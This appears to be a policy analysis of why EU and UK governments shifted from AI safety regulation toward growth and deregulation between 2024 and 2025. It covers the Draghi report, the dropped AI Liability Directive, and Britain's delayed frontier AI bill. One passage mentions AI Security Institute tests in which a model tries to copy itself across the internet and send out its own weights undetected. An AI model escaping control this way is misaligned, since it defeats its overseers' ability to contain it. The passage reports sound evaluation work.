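The simplest explanation for the change in official language is that two years passed without a visible disaster. This explanation applies best to fears about events with a known date. In 2024 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's threat to that year's elections. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and Kraus notes that there was no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. Discussion there had turned to opportunities and to Europe's fear that its own regulation would leave it in last place.

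The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 was weak evidence against the extinction warnings of 2023, because most of them concerned future systems much more powerful than ChatGPT. But politicians have to choose among many possible dangers, and they can easily put off dealing with one that still has not happened.

Familiarity may also have made AI seem less threatening. A 2025/26 government survey by DSIT found that 56 percent of British adults used AI that replies to them in text or speech. Yet in YouGov's December 2025 poll, even people aged 18 to 24, the heaviest users, were more likely to say their trust had fallen than risen. Everyday use may explain the French and German enthusiasm for AI products, but in Britain users seem to have remained suspicious.

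Some American Republicans have meanwhile come to regard the word "safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policy on race, gender and speech. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. Kraus explains that the suspicion had some basis, because the G7's code of conduct covered misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as dangerous models. The British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

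This explains the missing word very well, because a government that wanted American cooperation on cyberattacks or biological weapons had good reason to call the subject security. It explains the lost thresholds less well, because they concerned weapons and loss of control, which have little to do with speech or bias. The quarrel was also mainly American. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examine how British attitudes to AI vary with political orientation, but that variation does not mean British voters associated safety testing with censorship.

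Some critics went further and argued that talk of extinction served the large companies by making their products sound powerful, drawing attention away from present harms and encouraging rules that only rich developers could afford. The argument suited governments with smaller companies to promote. In Paris, the French hosts hung banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and played down what they called "exaggerated anxieties", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary that urged governments to keep working on AI risk.

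Later events count against the theory that AI companies warned of extinction to obtain rules that would keep out rivals. If that had been their motive, the largest developers should have kept asking for such rules. But Hersey reports that by the Paris summit OpenAI was telling Europe to loosen its regulation if it wanted investment in AI infrastructure. Even if the theory was wrong about motives, it could still influence policy, because a minister could use it to dismiss the warnings without claiming to know whether they were true.

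### Cause, permission or consequence

Falling public worry is unlikely to have caused the shift, because there is no good evidence that worry fell. The low priority voters gave AI probably did make the shift easier. A British minister who postponed an AI law faced voters who distrusted AI but were more likely to judge the government on prices and hospitals. That was just as true in 2023 and 2024, when governments were planning AI rules, so it cannot explain why they changed course in 2025.

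Officials' attention to these warnings did fall, but mostly at the same time as policy changed. Britain published its growth plan and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, a month before the Paris statement. The best evidence for an earlier decline is the milder language the Seoul leaders used in May 2024, but the detailed plans their ministers issued the next day count against it.

Some of the decline in attention resulted from decisions governments had already made. The French hosts of the Paris summit wanted it to be about action. According to RUSI's commentary, they sidelined the 100 scientists behind an international report on AI safety and included no follow-up with the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul. Reporters and ministers in Paris therefore had less about severe risks to respond to.

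Kraus's history of the G7 suggests that 2023 was the unusual year. From 2016 to 2018, G7 members wrote about AI mostly as a source of growth, with risks in second place, and by 2025 they were doing so again. On this view, ChatGPT and the warnings that followed gave safety a temporary advantage over an older and more durable interest in growth. As that advantage faded, the new rules had fewer defenders, but delaying them also required people who wanted a delay.

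The EU's choice of which rules to delay also suggests that its governments had not simply stopped believing in catastrophe. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, where the expected harms are more ordinary, but kept the duties on the most capable models, which exist largely because of fears of catastrophe and would have been the obvious ones to drop if those fears had gone.

Britain at first seems to fit the explanation better, because the law it shelved was for developers of the most powerful models. But the law stalled even though public concern about AI had not disappeared. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that in April 2026 seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's effect on the economy. By September, after a new series of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described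 concern as growing. The business secretary still rejected a frontier AI law that December.

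## Europe's weak growth and the case against regulation, 2024 to early 2025

European governments worried about weak growth for more than twenty years before they treated it as a reason to loosen AI rules. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote in the foreword to *The future of European competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the European Commission, that successive growth strategies had come and gone without changing the trend. To explain the shift by stagnation, one therefore has to identify something that changed around 2024, and that change must predate Trump's return to count as a separate cause.

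Five steps took the EU from a general worry about growth to the withdrawal of an AI proposal.

| Step | Date | Before Trump's election (5 November 2024)? | Before his inauguration (20 January 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta report on the single market | 18 April 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Draghi report on competitiveness | 9 September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Budapest Declaration | 8 November 2024 | No, but drafts of 24 October and 2 November were | Yes |
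| Competitiveness Compass | 29 January 2025 | No | No |
| Announced withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | 11 February 2025 | No | No |

### The Letta report

In June 2023 the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, called for an independent report on the single market (ERA Portal Austria, *Much more than a Market*). The single market is the set of common rules that lets goods, services, money and workers cross borders within the EU. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, presented the report in April 2024. He argued that Europeans had designed the single market for a smaller world, when the Soviet Union still existed and the EU had fewer than half its present members (Letta 2024, *Much more than a Market*). He wanted to add a "fifth freedom" for research, innovation and education.

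Letta's report mainly concerned the remaining barriers between national markets, but business groups also found support in it for lighter rules. The *AEU Summary* (2024) from AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, listed the need to reduce regulatory burdens, especially on small firms, among its key takeaways from the report.

At the meeting where Letta presented the report, the leaders called for a "new European competitiveness deal", a phrase that the Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions on the future of European competitiveness* (2024) later repeated. A few days afterwards, the Centre for European Reform's *Enrico Letta's report* (2024) criticised EU leaders' "current obsession with competitiveness". That was more than six months before the American election. The focus on competitiveness did not yet threaten the AI Act, which the governments gave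 final approval in May 2024.

### Draghi's argument

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for his report in September 2023, according to the European Commission's web page *The future of European competitiveness*. He published it eight weeks before the American election.

The size of the EU's economic gap with the United States depends heavily on how it is measured. In 2015 prices, the EU's economy was slightly more than 15 percent smaller than the American one in 2002 and 30 percent smaller in 2023. Adjusted for differences in the cost of living, it was only 12 percent smaller in 2023. The gap per person is wider because the EU has more people. With the same adjustment, the EU's GDP per head was 31 percent lower in 2002 and 34 percent lower in 2023. In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi attributed around 70 percent of the 2023 gap in GDP per head to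 lower productivity.

If American GDP per head is set at 100, the EU's is 66, a gap of 34 points. Seventy percent of that gap, or about 24 points, arises because Europeans produce less per hour worked. The other 10 points arise mainly because they work fewer hours. These figures don't explain why European productivity is lower, and regulation is only one possible reason.

European labour productivity rose from 22 percent of the American level in 1945 to 95 percent in 1995, then fell back below 80 percent. Draghi himself thought this happened mostly because Europe failed to build large internet companies and was slow to use digital tools in the rest of the economy. He supported this by removing the main computing and communications sectors from the comparison. Without them, annual productivity growth from 2000 to 2019 was 0.8 percent in the United States and 0.6 percent in ten EU countries,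 and he thought that data for the whole EU would close the remaining gap.

He also reported that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had been started from scratch in the previous fifty years, while Americans had created six worth more than €1 trillion. AI start-ups in the EU received 6 percent of global AI start-up funding, compared with 61 percent for those in the United States.

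According to this diagnosis, Europe had fallen behind because it missed the internet. AI was therefore a second chance, and Draghi wrote that "a window has opened". A minister who accepted this had a new reason to care about the AI Act, because any rule that slowed AI might also delay the recovery of the whole economy.

Draghi said little about the AI Act itself. In his report's main volume, he used it as an example of laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. He objected to its computing threshold for extra duties, which some leading models had already passed. He also counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Large companies, many of them foreign, could afford to comply with these rules, but young European companies might not be able to.

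Draghi argued that limits on storing and processing data raised costs and made it harder to assemble the large data sets that developers need to train AI. Governments also applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, in different ways. In the second volume of his report, he praised the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes his proposal to simplify the privacy rules, apply them uniformly and remove their overlaps with the AI Act.

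These requests fell well short of dismantling the Act. A year later, Euronews (2025) reported that Draghi wanted to go further and pause the rules for high-risk systems.

### The Budapest Declaration and the Competitiveness Compass

EU leaders met in Budapest on 8 November 2024, three days after Trump's victory, and promised a "simplification revolution". Most of the wording predates the election, although the timing makes it look like a response. The Council of the European Union's first draft, *Draft Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal* (2024), dated 24 October, already included a plan to "dramatically reduce" administrative burdens and cut reporting by at least 25 percent. The phrase "simplification revolution" was in the text by the Council's second revision, dated 2 November. The member states' ambassadors discussed that version on 4 November, the day before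 Americans voted, according to Agence Europe's *Draft Budapest Declaration cut back as negotiations progress*.

The final text, the European Council's *Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal*, was a little stronger. The leaders now wanted to cut "regulatory" burdens as well as administrative ones, and they gave the Commission until mid-2025 to make proposals. The election may have encouraged these late changes, but most of the substance was already in place.

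The leaders did not mention AI in the declaration, although it had appeared twice in the October draft. They committed to lighter rules in general but did not specify which rules they would remove.

EU leaders were also selective about Draghi's advice. He had called for annual investment to rise by about 5 percentage points of GDP, partly with money that the EU would borrow jointly. The leaders agreed only to "explore" new funding instruments, and Agence Europe described funding as a sensitive subject in the negotiations. They did set a numerical target and a deadline for simplification, which was probably easier to accept because it required no new taxes or shared debt.

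The Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic plan for the next five years, followed on 29 January 2025. It came nine days after Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1, but its three broad goals came from Draghi's report, published months earlier: to close the innovation gap, to combine lower carbon emissions with competitiveness, and to reduce dependence on other countries. The Commission also promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent, and by 35 percent for small and medium-sized companies. The basic 25 percent target was older than Draghi's report, which referred to a 25 percent cut in reporting as already announced.

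### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the loss, which is difficult without access to the system. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the company's fault led to the system's output, unless the company could show otherwise.

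EU governments were unenthusiastic about the proposed AI Liability Directive from the start. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes diplomats as indifferent and notes that the EU was already revising its law on liability for defective products to cover software. Work on the directive stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act, and resumed in July 2024.

By October, objections to the proposed AI Liability Directive had appeared in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of comments from 14 governments. Belgium thought the directive too complicated for the little it offered victims, who would still have to prove that the system's output caused the damage. Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were needed when nobody had experience of such cases. Denmark wanted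 to limit them to high-risk systems. A week later, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that several governments were questioning the directive's whole rationale.

The technology industry joined the opposition to the AI Liability Directive on the day of the American election. "The easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place," said the head of DIGITALEUROPE, the industry's lobby group, in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024). France, Italy and Denmark were among the governments that doubted the directive's value at a technical meeting on 11 November, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

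The AI Liability Directive still had some support in early 2025. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that on 21 January Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of it in the European Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* notes that Poland, which then held the Council presidency, was also interested in continuing. Three weeks after Voss's announcement, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the directive, the same day that JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris.

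Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, linked the withdrawal to Vance's speech. The speech itself is an unlikely cause, because the decision was part of a work programme for the whole Commission, which officials had almost certainly begun writing before that afternoon. But Datta and Hartmann also wrote that the Commission "added" the directive to the list in the final programme, so the decision may have come late, and Washington's views were known before Vance spoke. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) seems about right in concluding that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor.

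The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave two more reasons in April, saying that governments would have applied the directive differently and that the EU had to simplify its digital rules before adding new ones (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Some members of the Parliament blamed industry pressure instead.

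Only Virkkunen's point about simplification comes from the growth agenda. The governments' objections of October 2024 were mostly legal, about national law and overlaps with other rules. The decision to drop the directive is therefore weaker evidence for the stagnation explanation than its timing suggests. The push for simplification probably gave the Commission a convenient moment to drop a directive that few governments wanted.

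The decision was also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind that push. Letta and Draghi both complained that companies faced different rules in each country, and the withdrawal, which became official in October 2025, left national rules on AI liability as varied as before. Voss argued that common liability rules were necessary for "a true digital single market".

### Whether regulation slows European growth

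The timing of the EU's digital regulation limits how much of the income gap with the United States it can explain. The EU's GDP per head was already 31 percent below the American level in 2002, and it was 34 percent below in 2023. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and the AI Act in 2024, so about nine tenths of the 2023 gap predates both. Europe might have caught up a little without these rules, and older regulation may also have done harm, but the AI Act came too late to have slowed growth up to 2023.

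In *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), Bruegel, an economic research institute in Brussels, describes regulation as one possible contributor to Europe's problems and "probably not the most important". The paper is more critical of the Commission for proposing its omnibus packages, which amend several laws at once, without the impact assessments that normally accompany its proposals. The Commission argued that the demand for change was too urgent to wait for assessments, but without them it had no estimate of how much growth the changes would bring.

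The Commission had been no more candid when it added rules. Bruegel reviewed the Commission's assessments of 14 important digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned possible harm to growth.

A dispute over one of Draghi's figures shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. In September 2025 Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for EU companies compared with American ones. Bruegel replied that the law is meant to raise this cost, because it forbids companies to collect personal data they do not need. Some of the increase may come from paperwork that the EU could remove without harming anyone. The rest comes from protecting privacy, and removing it would help companies at their customers' expense. The 20 percent figure does not show how large each part is. Other research has found that privacy rules can reduce profits but can also make people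 more willing to use digital services.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explains Europe's weakness differently in her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She blames the fragmented European market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and Europe's difficulty in attracting talented people from abroad. If she is right, repealing the AI Act might not be enough for the EU to produce a company like Google.

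Draghi agreed with much of this but saw a closer link to regulation. In his view, European start-ups attract less investment partly because they have less room to grow in a divided market. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The market is divided partly because each country has its own rules or adds requirements to EU ones. On this account, regulation is a larger cause than Bradford's list implies, but the remedy is more uniform European law, which is hard to reconcile with withdrawing proposals for it.

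A better reply to Bruegel and Bradford concerns the AI Act's future effects. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) argues that AI's economic benefits come mostly from its spread through ordinary businesses, and that small European companies have been slow to adopt digital technology. According to Draghi, 30 percent of large EU companies used AI in 2023, but only 7 percent of small and medium-sized ones did. The AI Act did not cause that gap, since it was not yet law, but it could widen the gap if small companies avoid useful software for fear of the high-risk duties. No one could test this in early 2025, because those duties had not taken effect.

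William Echikson of CEPA goes furthest on the other side, arguing that simplification will not be enough and Europe will eventually have to deregulate. More than 60 percent of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, but companies have an incentive to complain about rules, and this kind of survey cannot show how much they would invest without them. The evidence suggests that digital regulation has some economic cost but explains little of the existing gap. How much it will cost in AI is still unknown.

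### What changed in 2024

Ministers act on the explanations they accept, so the belief that regulation holds back growth could have caused the shift even if regulation is only a minor cause of slow growth. It is therefore more useful to ask why so many ministers accepted this explanation in 2024, when growth had already been weak for decades, than to ask how much regulation slows growth.

Slow growth had become harder to bear partly because, as Draghi noted, Europe had lost expanding world trade, cheap Russian gas and the American military protection that had let governments spend less on defence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the loss of Russian gas cost the EU more than a year's growth, and in 2024 its companies still paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The workforce was also about to shrink, and Draghi estimated that if productivity kept growing at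 its recent rate of 0.7 percent a year, the economy would not grow at all before 2050.

These pressures made action urgent, but they could have led to many policies unrelated to AI. Attention turned to AI because of ChatGPT's success and Draghi's claim that Europe had gone wrong with the internet. Opponents of the AI Act had previously argued about a draft, but it had just become law and companies now faced compliance deadlines. In June 2024, EU leaders had agreed their priorities for the next five years. Draghi's report arrived while the new Commission, due to take office at the end of the year, was still drawing up its programme.

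There is some reason to doubt the growth arguments that EU officials gave in 2025. According to CEPA, von der Leyen wanted to avoid appearing to give in to American pressure, and competitiveness was a more dignified reason for changing the rules. The same doubt does not apply to the 2024 documents, which show that European leaders already wanted lighter regulation before Trump's election. Von der Leyen commissioned Draghi's report more than a year before the election, and the leaders' staff had drafted most of the Budapest promises before Americans voted.

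The concern about growth was also vague. The same leaders who worried about competitiveness in April 2024 approved the AI Act in May. When Draghi criticised the Act that September, he objected specifically to the extra duties on the most powerful models, which the Digital Omnibus later left in place. Concern about growth made European governments willing to reopen their digital laws, but other factors determined which parts they chose to delay.

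## Britain's growth plan and its postponed AI bill, July 2024 to mid-2025

Because Britain had left the EU, it was not bound by the AI Act and had no AI law of its own to revise. The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models and the fastest sustained economic growth in the G7. Over the following year, the government published an ambitious growth plan for AI and repeatedly postponed the promised law.

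The growth plan and the postponements of the AI bill need separate explanations, because they were not a single turn towards Trump's America. Ministers commissioned the plan almost four months before his election, and its author wanted them to settle the rules for frontier models quickly.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, commissioned the plan in July 2024, according to his statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK government, 2025). He gave the work to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had led preparations for the Bletchley summit under the previous government.

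Clifford made 50 recommendations in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January. He wanted the government to expand public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, and to create "AI growth zones" where data centres would get electricity and planning permission faster. He also proposed a unit to support British national champions in frontier AI. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said he would take forward all 50. But in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), officials agreed to 47, partly agreed to two, and said only that a consultation was under way on the remaining one, which concerned copyright.

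The plan responded to a long-standing economic problem. In July 2024, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the British economy could grow by only 1.3 percent a year in the long run, partly because of weak productivity and years of low investment. They thought AI might raise that rate but stressed that its effect was highly uncertain.

Economic growth stalled after Clifford started work. The economy grew by 0.7 percent in the first quarter of 2024 and 0.4 percent in the second, according to the BBC's *UK economy had zero growth between July and September*. The ONS then found no growth in the third quarter, and the Bank of England expected none in the fourth.

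Government borrowing was also becoming more expensive. Five days before the plan came out, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds reached 4.82 percent, according to The Irish Times' *UK 10-year borrowing costs hit highest level since 2008* (2025). City AM's *UK long-term borrowing costs hit highest level since 1998* put the government's planned borrowing for the financial year at £297 billion, the second-highest figure on record. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, had left herself only £9.9 billion of room under her main fiscal rule. Pittaway and Smith's *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook Q1 2025* (2025) found that the rise in borrowing costs had mostly international causes, but the government still had to pay the higher interest.

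These pressures came too late to prompt the plan, but they probably explain why ministers promoted it so hard. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government had few conventional ways to improve public services. It had promised not to raise taxes on working people, its own rules limited borrowing, and earlier governments had already spent a decade looking for efficiencies. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had suggested that AI might save the public sector up to £40 billion a year.

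### The productivity estimate

The UK government's main figure was larger still. *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it, and valued the gains at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

According to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), the IMF expected AI to add between 0.9 and 1.5 percent a year to the British economy. The government quoted only the top figure. An extra 1.5 percent a year compounds to about 16 percent over ten years, which matches the IMF's upper estimate of how much larger the economy could become. Added to potential growth of 1.3 percent, it would more than double the country's growth rate, and even 0.9 percent would raise that rate by about two thirds.

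The estimate for Britain was much higher than the IMF's estimate for the world as a whole, a gain of 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year. The IMF expected Britain to do well because of its skilled workers, large service industries and existing regulatory framework, among other things. The British estimate therefore gave ministers a good reason to spread AI through the economy, but it did not show that a law on frontier models would reduce Britain's growth.

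### Regulators and the growth plan

Clifford wanted regulators to do more for growth. Many British regulators already have a legal "growth duty" to consider the economic effects of their work. He proposed that ministries stress safe AI innovation in their guidance to regulators, and that every regulator publish an annual account of how it had helped AI to produce growth. In case these measures failed, he suggested a central body that could issue trial licences for AI products and override a sector's rules.

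The government accepted the guidance but replaced the reporting requirement with a request, made only to regulators with significant AI activity. Its response did not take up the proposal for a central body. In the same month, it forced out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which showed regulators what it expected of them. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, describe his replacement, Doug Gurr, as having close ties to the technology sector.

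All this mainly concerned the use of AI in fields such as medicine and transport. On frontier models, Clifford asked for more support for AISI and wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate them. In its response, the government promised to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, giving spring 2025 as the date. The growth plan therefore did not replace the bill. The government made this promise ten weeks after Trump's election and a week before his inauguration.

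### A bill for a handful of companies

In opposition, Kyle had called Rishi Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to rush into AI regulation after Bletchley. Labour's manifesto then promised binding rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie and colleagues note that in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, the new government mentioned legislation but did not fully commit to a bill in the first session of Parliament. They suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere, a fear that would have predated Trump's election.

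In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. The planned bill was short, and would have made this voluntary agreement legally binding, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025). It would have placed little direct burden on companies that were already honouring the agreement. But companies could no longer have withdrawn, and they might reasonably have expected a later government to add further duties.

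| Date | Government's position | Expected timing of a law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech mentions legislation on the most powerful models | A short bill before Christmas, by later accounts |
| November 2024 | Kyle says he will legislate | Within the next year |
| 13 January 2025 | Response to Clifford promises a consultation | Consultation in spring 2025 |
| February 2025 | Labour sources report a delay | No bill before the summer |
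| June 2025 | Kyle plans a wider bill that includes copyright | After the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026 |

Starmer had already made the law sound less urgent when he launched the growth plan on 13 January. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The main purpose of the bill, however, was to guarantee that testing. Starmer could put testing first only because companies were cooperating voluntarily, and as long as they did, a minister could argue that the law could wait.

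### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the renamed institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services.

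The name change looked like a concession to Washington. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, described it as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Meyer wrote that the institute had dropped its work on risks to society and no longer seemed to be studying whether AI might escape human control.

The institute gave up work it had done under Sunak, when it examined how biased AI might affect transport or the emergency services and invited grant applications on such subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said it was unclear who would now deal with these harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons technology committee that his ministry was handling bias through other programmes, including one that supports tools to reduce discrimination.

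But AISI kept studying loss of control. In the same letter, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain should not ignore this. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists autonomous systems as one of six areas of risk. AISI's researchers had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model tries to send out its own trained parameters without being detected. Some social questions also remained on the agenda, such as whether AI could manipulate people. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes a later project on the behaviour and control of AI, whose partners include Amazon, Anthropic and AISI's Canadian counterpart.

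The government therefore dropped a word and a subject that American conservatives disliked, but kept most of the research. Ritchie and colleagues think the British may have wanted to match their allies' language, and judge that the institute's fundamental aims did not change.

Ministers are unlikely to have postponed the bill because they had stopped believing in catastrophic risk. They kept funding research on that risk, and Kyle defended the research in writing the month the bill was delayed.

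### The Guardian's sources on the February delay

On 24 February 2025 *The Guardian* reported, citing three anonymous Labour sources who knew about the plans, that the bill was unlikely to appear before the summer. One, a senior figure, said the bill had slipped well down the list of priorities and there were still no firm proposals for its contents. Another said a version had existed for months but was now in doubt because of Trump's election, and that ministers did not want to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

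Publicly, the government gave a different account. Jackson quotes a spokesperson for Kyle's ministry as saying that it still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment", and would launch a consultation "in due course". The spokesperson did not mention the United States. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, doubted this account. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of a bill was a response to JD Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach.

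The anonymous sources are worth taking seriously because they belonged to the governing party, and it embarrassed Labour to admit that a foreign election had put a manifesto promise in doubt. Their account also overlaps with the official one, since both mention investment.

But supporters of the bill may have spoken to the newspaper to shame ministers into publishing it. A minister's ally might also have preferred blaming Trump to admitting that the ministry had not decided what it wanted. The sources' descriptions of the bill are also hard to reconcile, although a draft that officials wrote and ministers never approved could explain the differences. In the published account, only one of the three sources tied the delay directly to Trump's election.

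A change in American law makes that source's explanation more plausible. An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 required American developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. A British testing law would have fitted reasonably well alongside it. Trump revoked the order soon after taking office, which made the same British law riskier to pass because it would then have been stricter than anything the federal government asked of these companies. Britain is also a fairly small market, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that a company might leave it rather than comply.

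The timing of the bill's delay fits Trump's inauguration better than his election. Kyle promised a law in November 2024, the month of the election, and in January the government promised a consultation. Ministers may have changed their minds after 20 January, or officials may have repeated a promise that ministers already doubted. DeepSeek's R1 came out at the same time, but the sources are not reported to have mentioned it.

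Trump's return probably triggered the February delay, and the older fear of losing investment was the underlying cause. This explanation deserves moderate confidence because the direct evidence comes from a few anonymous people who spoke to one newspaper.

### Technology companies and ministers

Lobbying could have produced the same fear. Technology companies had excellent access to the new government, and *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that Kyle was meeting the industry much more often than his Conservative predecessor had. Kyle said openly that some of these companies outspent the British state on innovation, and that ministers had to approach them with humility and "a sense of statecraft" they had once reserved for other countries.

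The government also depended on the companies to make its growth plan look credible. When Starmer launched it, three companies committed £14 billion to data centres and other projects in Britain, on top of £25 billion that investors had announced since the election. Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business endorsed the plan. Starmer told frontier developers that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world". Proposing an AI law after this would have been awkward, because most of these companies would have been among the first it affected.

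This evidence is weaker than the papers LobbyControl obtained on Aleph Alpha in Germany. It shows regular contact and a common interest in investment, but it does not show a company asking ministers to shelve the testing bill. The companies may not have needed to ask, because ministers who expect a company to object can drop a measure before it does, and outsiders would see the same result either way.

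Some of the economic arguments were also poor arguments against this particular bill. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in adopting AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Requiring a few developers to submit their models for testing would not obviously delay adoption by hospitals or accountants by five years. Ritchie and colleagues argue that most of the economic gains will come from using AI, so a country can gain a great deal even if it regulates the development of the most advanced models. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2026) later listed regulatory clarity among the conditions for higher productivity, and repeatedly postponing the bill had not provided that clarity.

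### Whether British policy had always put growth first

Critch and Luke, two researchers at the University of Manchester, trace Starmer's approach to Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy, which treated AI as a source of national growth, and reject the idea that Trump caused a sudden reversal. In their view, the governments of Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak were more cautious, and Starmer returned to May's emphasis on growth. The refusal to sign in Paris and the delay to the bill were consistent with the policy he had followed since taking office.

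The growth plan's date shows that Trump's return did not inspire it, and Labour had made growth its first mission before the July 2024 general election. The pressure for growth continued through the spring of 2025. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2025), published in May, forecast growth of only 1.2 percent for the year.

Ritchie and colleagues also support the case for continuity, although they describe the intervening years differently. They present Johnson's government as more permissive than May's, and note that Sunak's ministers called specific rules for models like ChatGPT "premature" in March 2023. On this reading, every recent British government had leaned towards light regulation, and Labour's promise of a binding law was the exception.

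The argument is less convincing when applied to the bill. Labour promised the testing law and faster growth at the same time, so its wish for growth cannot by itself explain why it kept the law on its agenda until January and then delayed it in February. Critch and Luke explain the delay by saying ministers knew AI executives would be less willing to invest in a country with stricter rules on models. *The Guardian*'s source said almost exactly the same thing. The domestic and American explanations overlap, because the investment Britain wanted came largely from American companies, and Trump's election changed what those companies could expect from their own government.

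### Copyright and the June postponement

The second postponement had a more ordinary political cause. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next King's Speech. Several sources thought the speech might be in May 2026.

AI developers train their models on large quantities of books, music and journalism, and it was unclear whether this was legal in Britain. Clifford had called for rules at least as competitive as the EU's. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which it favoured letting developers use copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Musicians, authors and publishers protested. The House of Lords then repeatedly amended a separate data bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and ministers spent much of the spring trying to pass the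 bill without the amendments. Ministers could end the dispute by promising to deal with copyright in a later AI bill.

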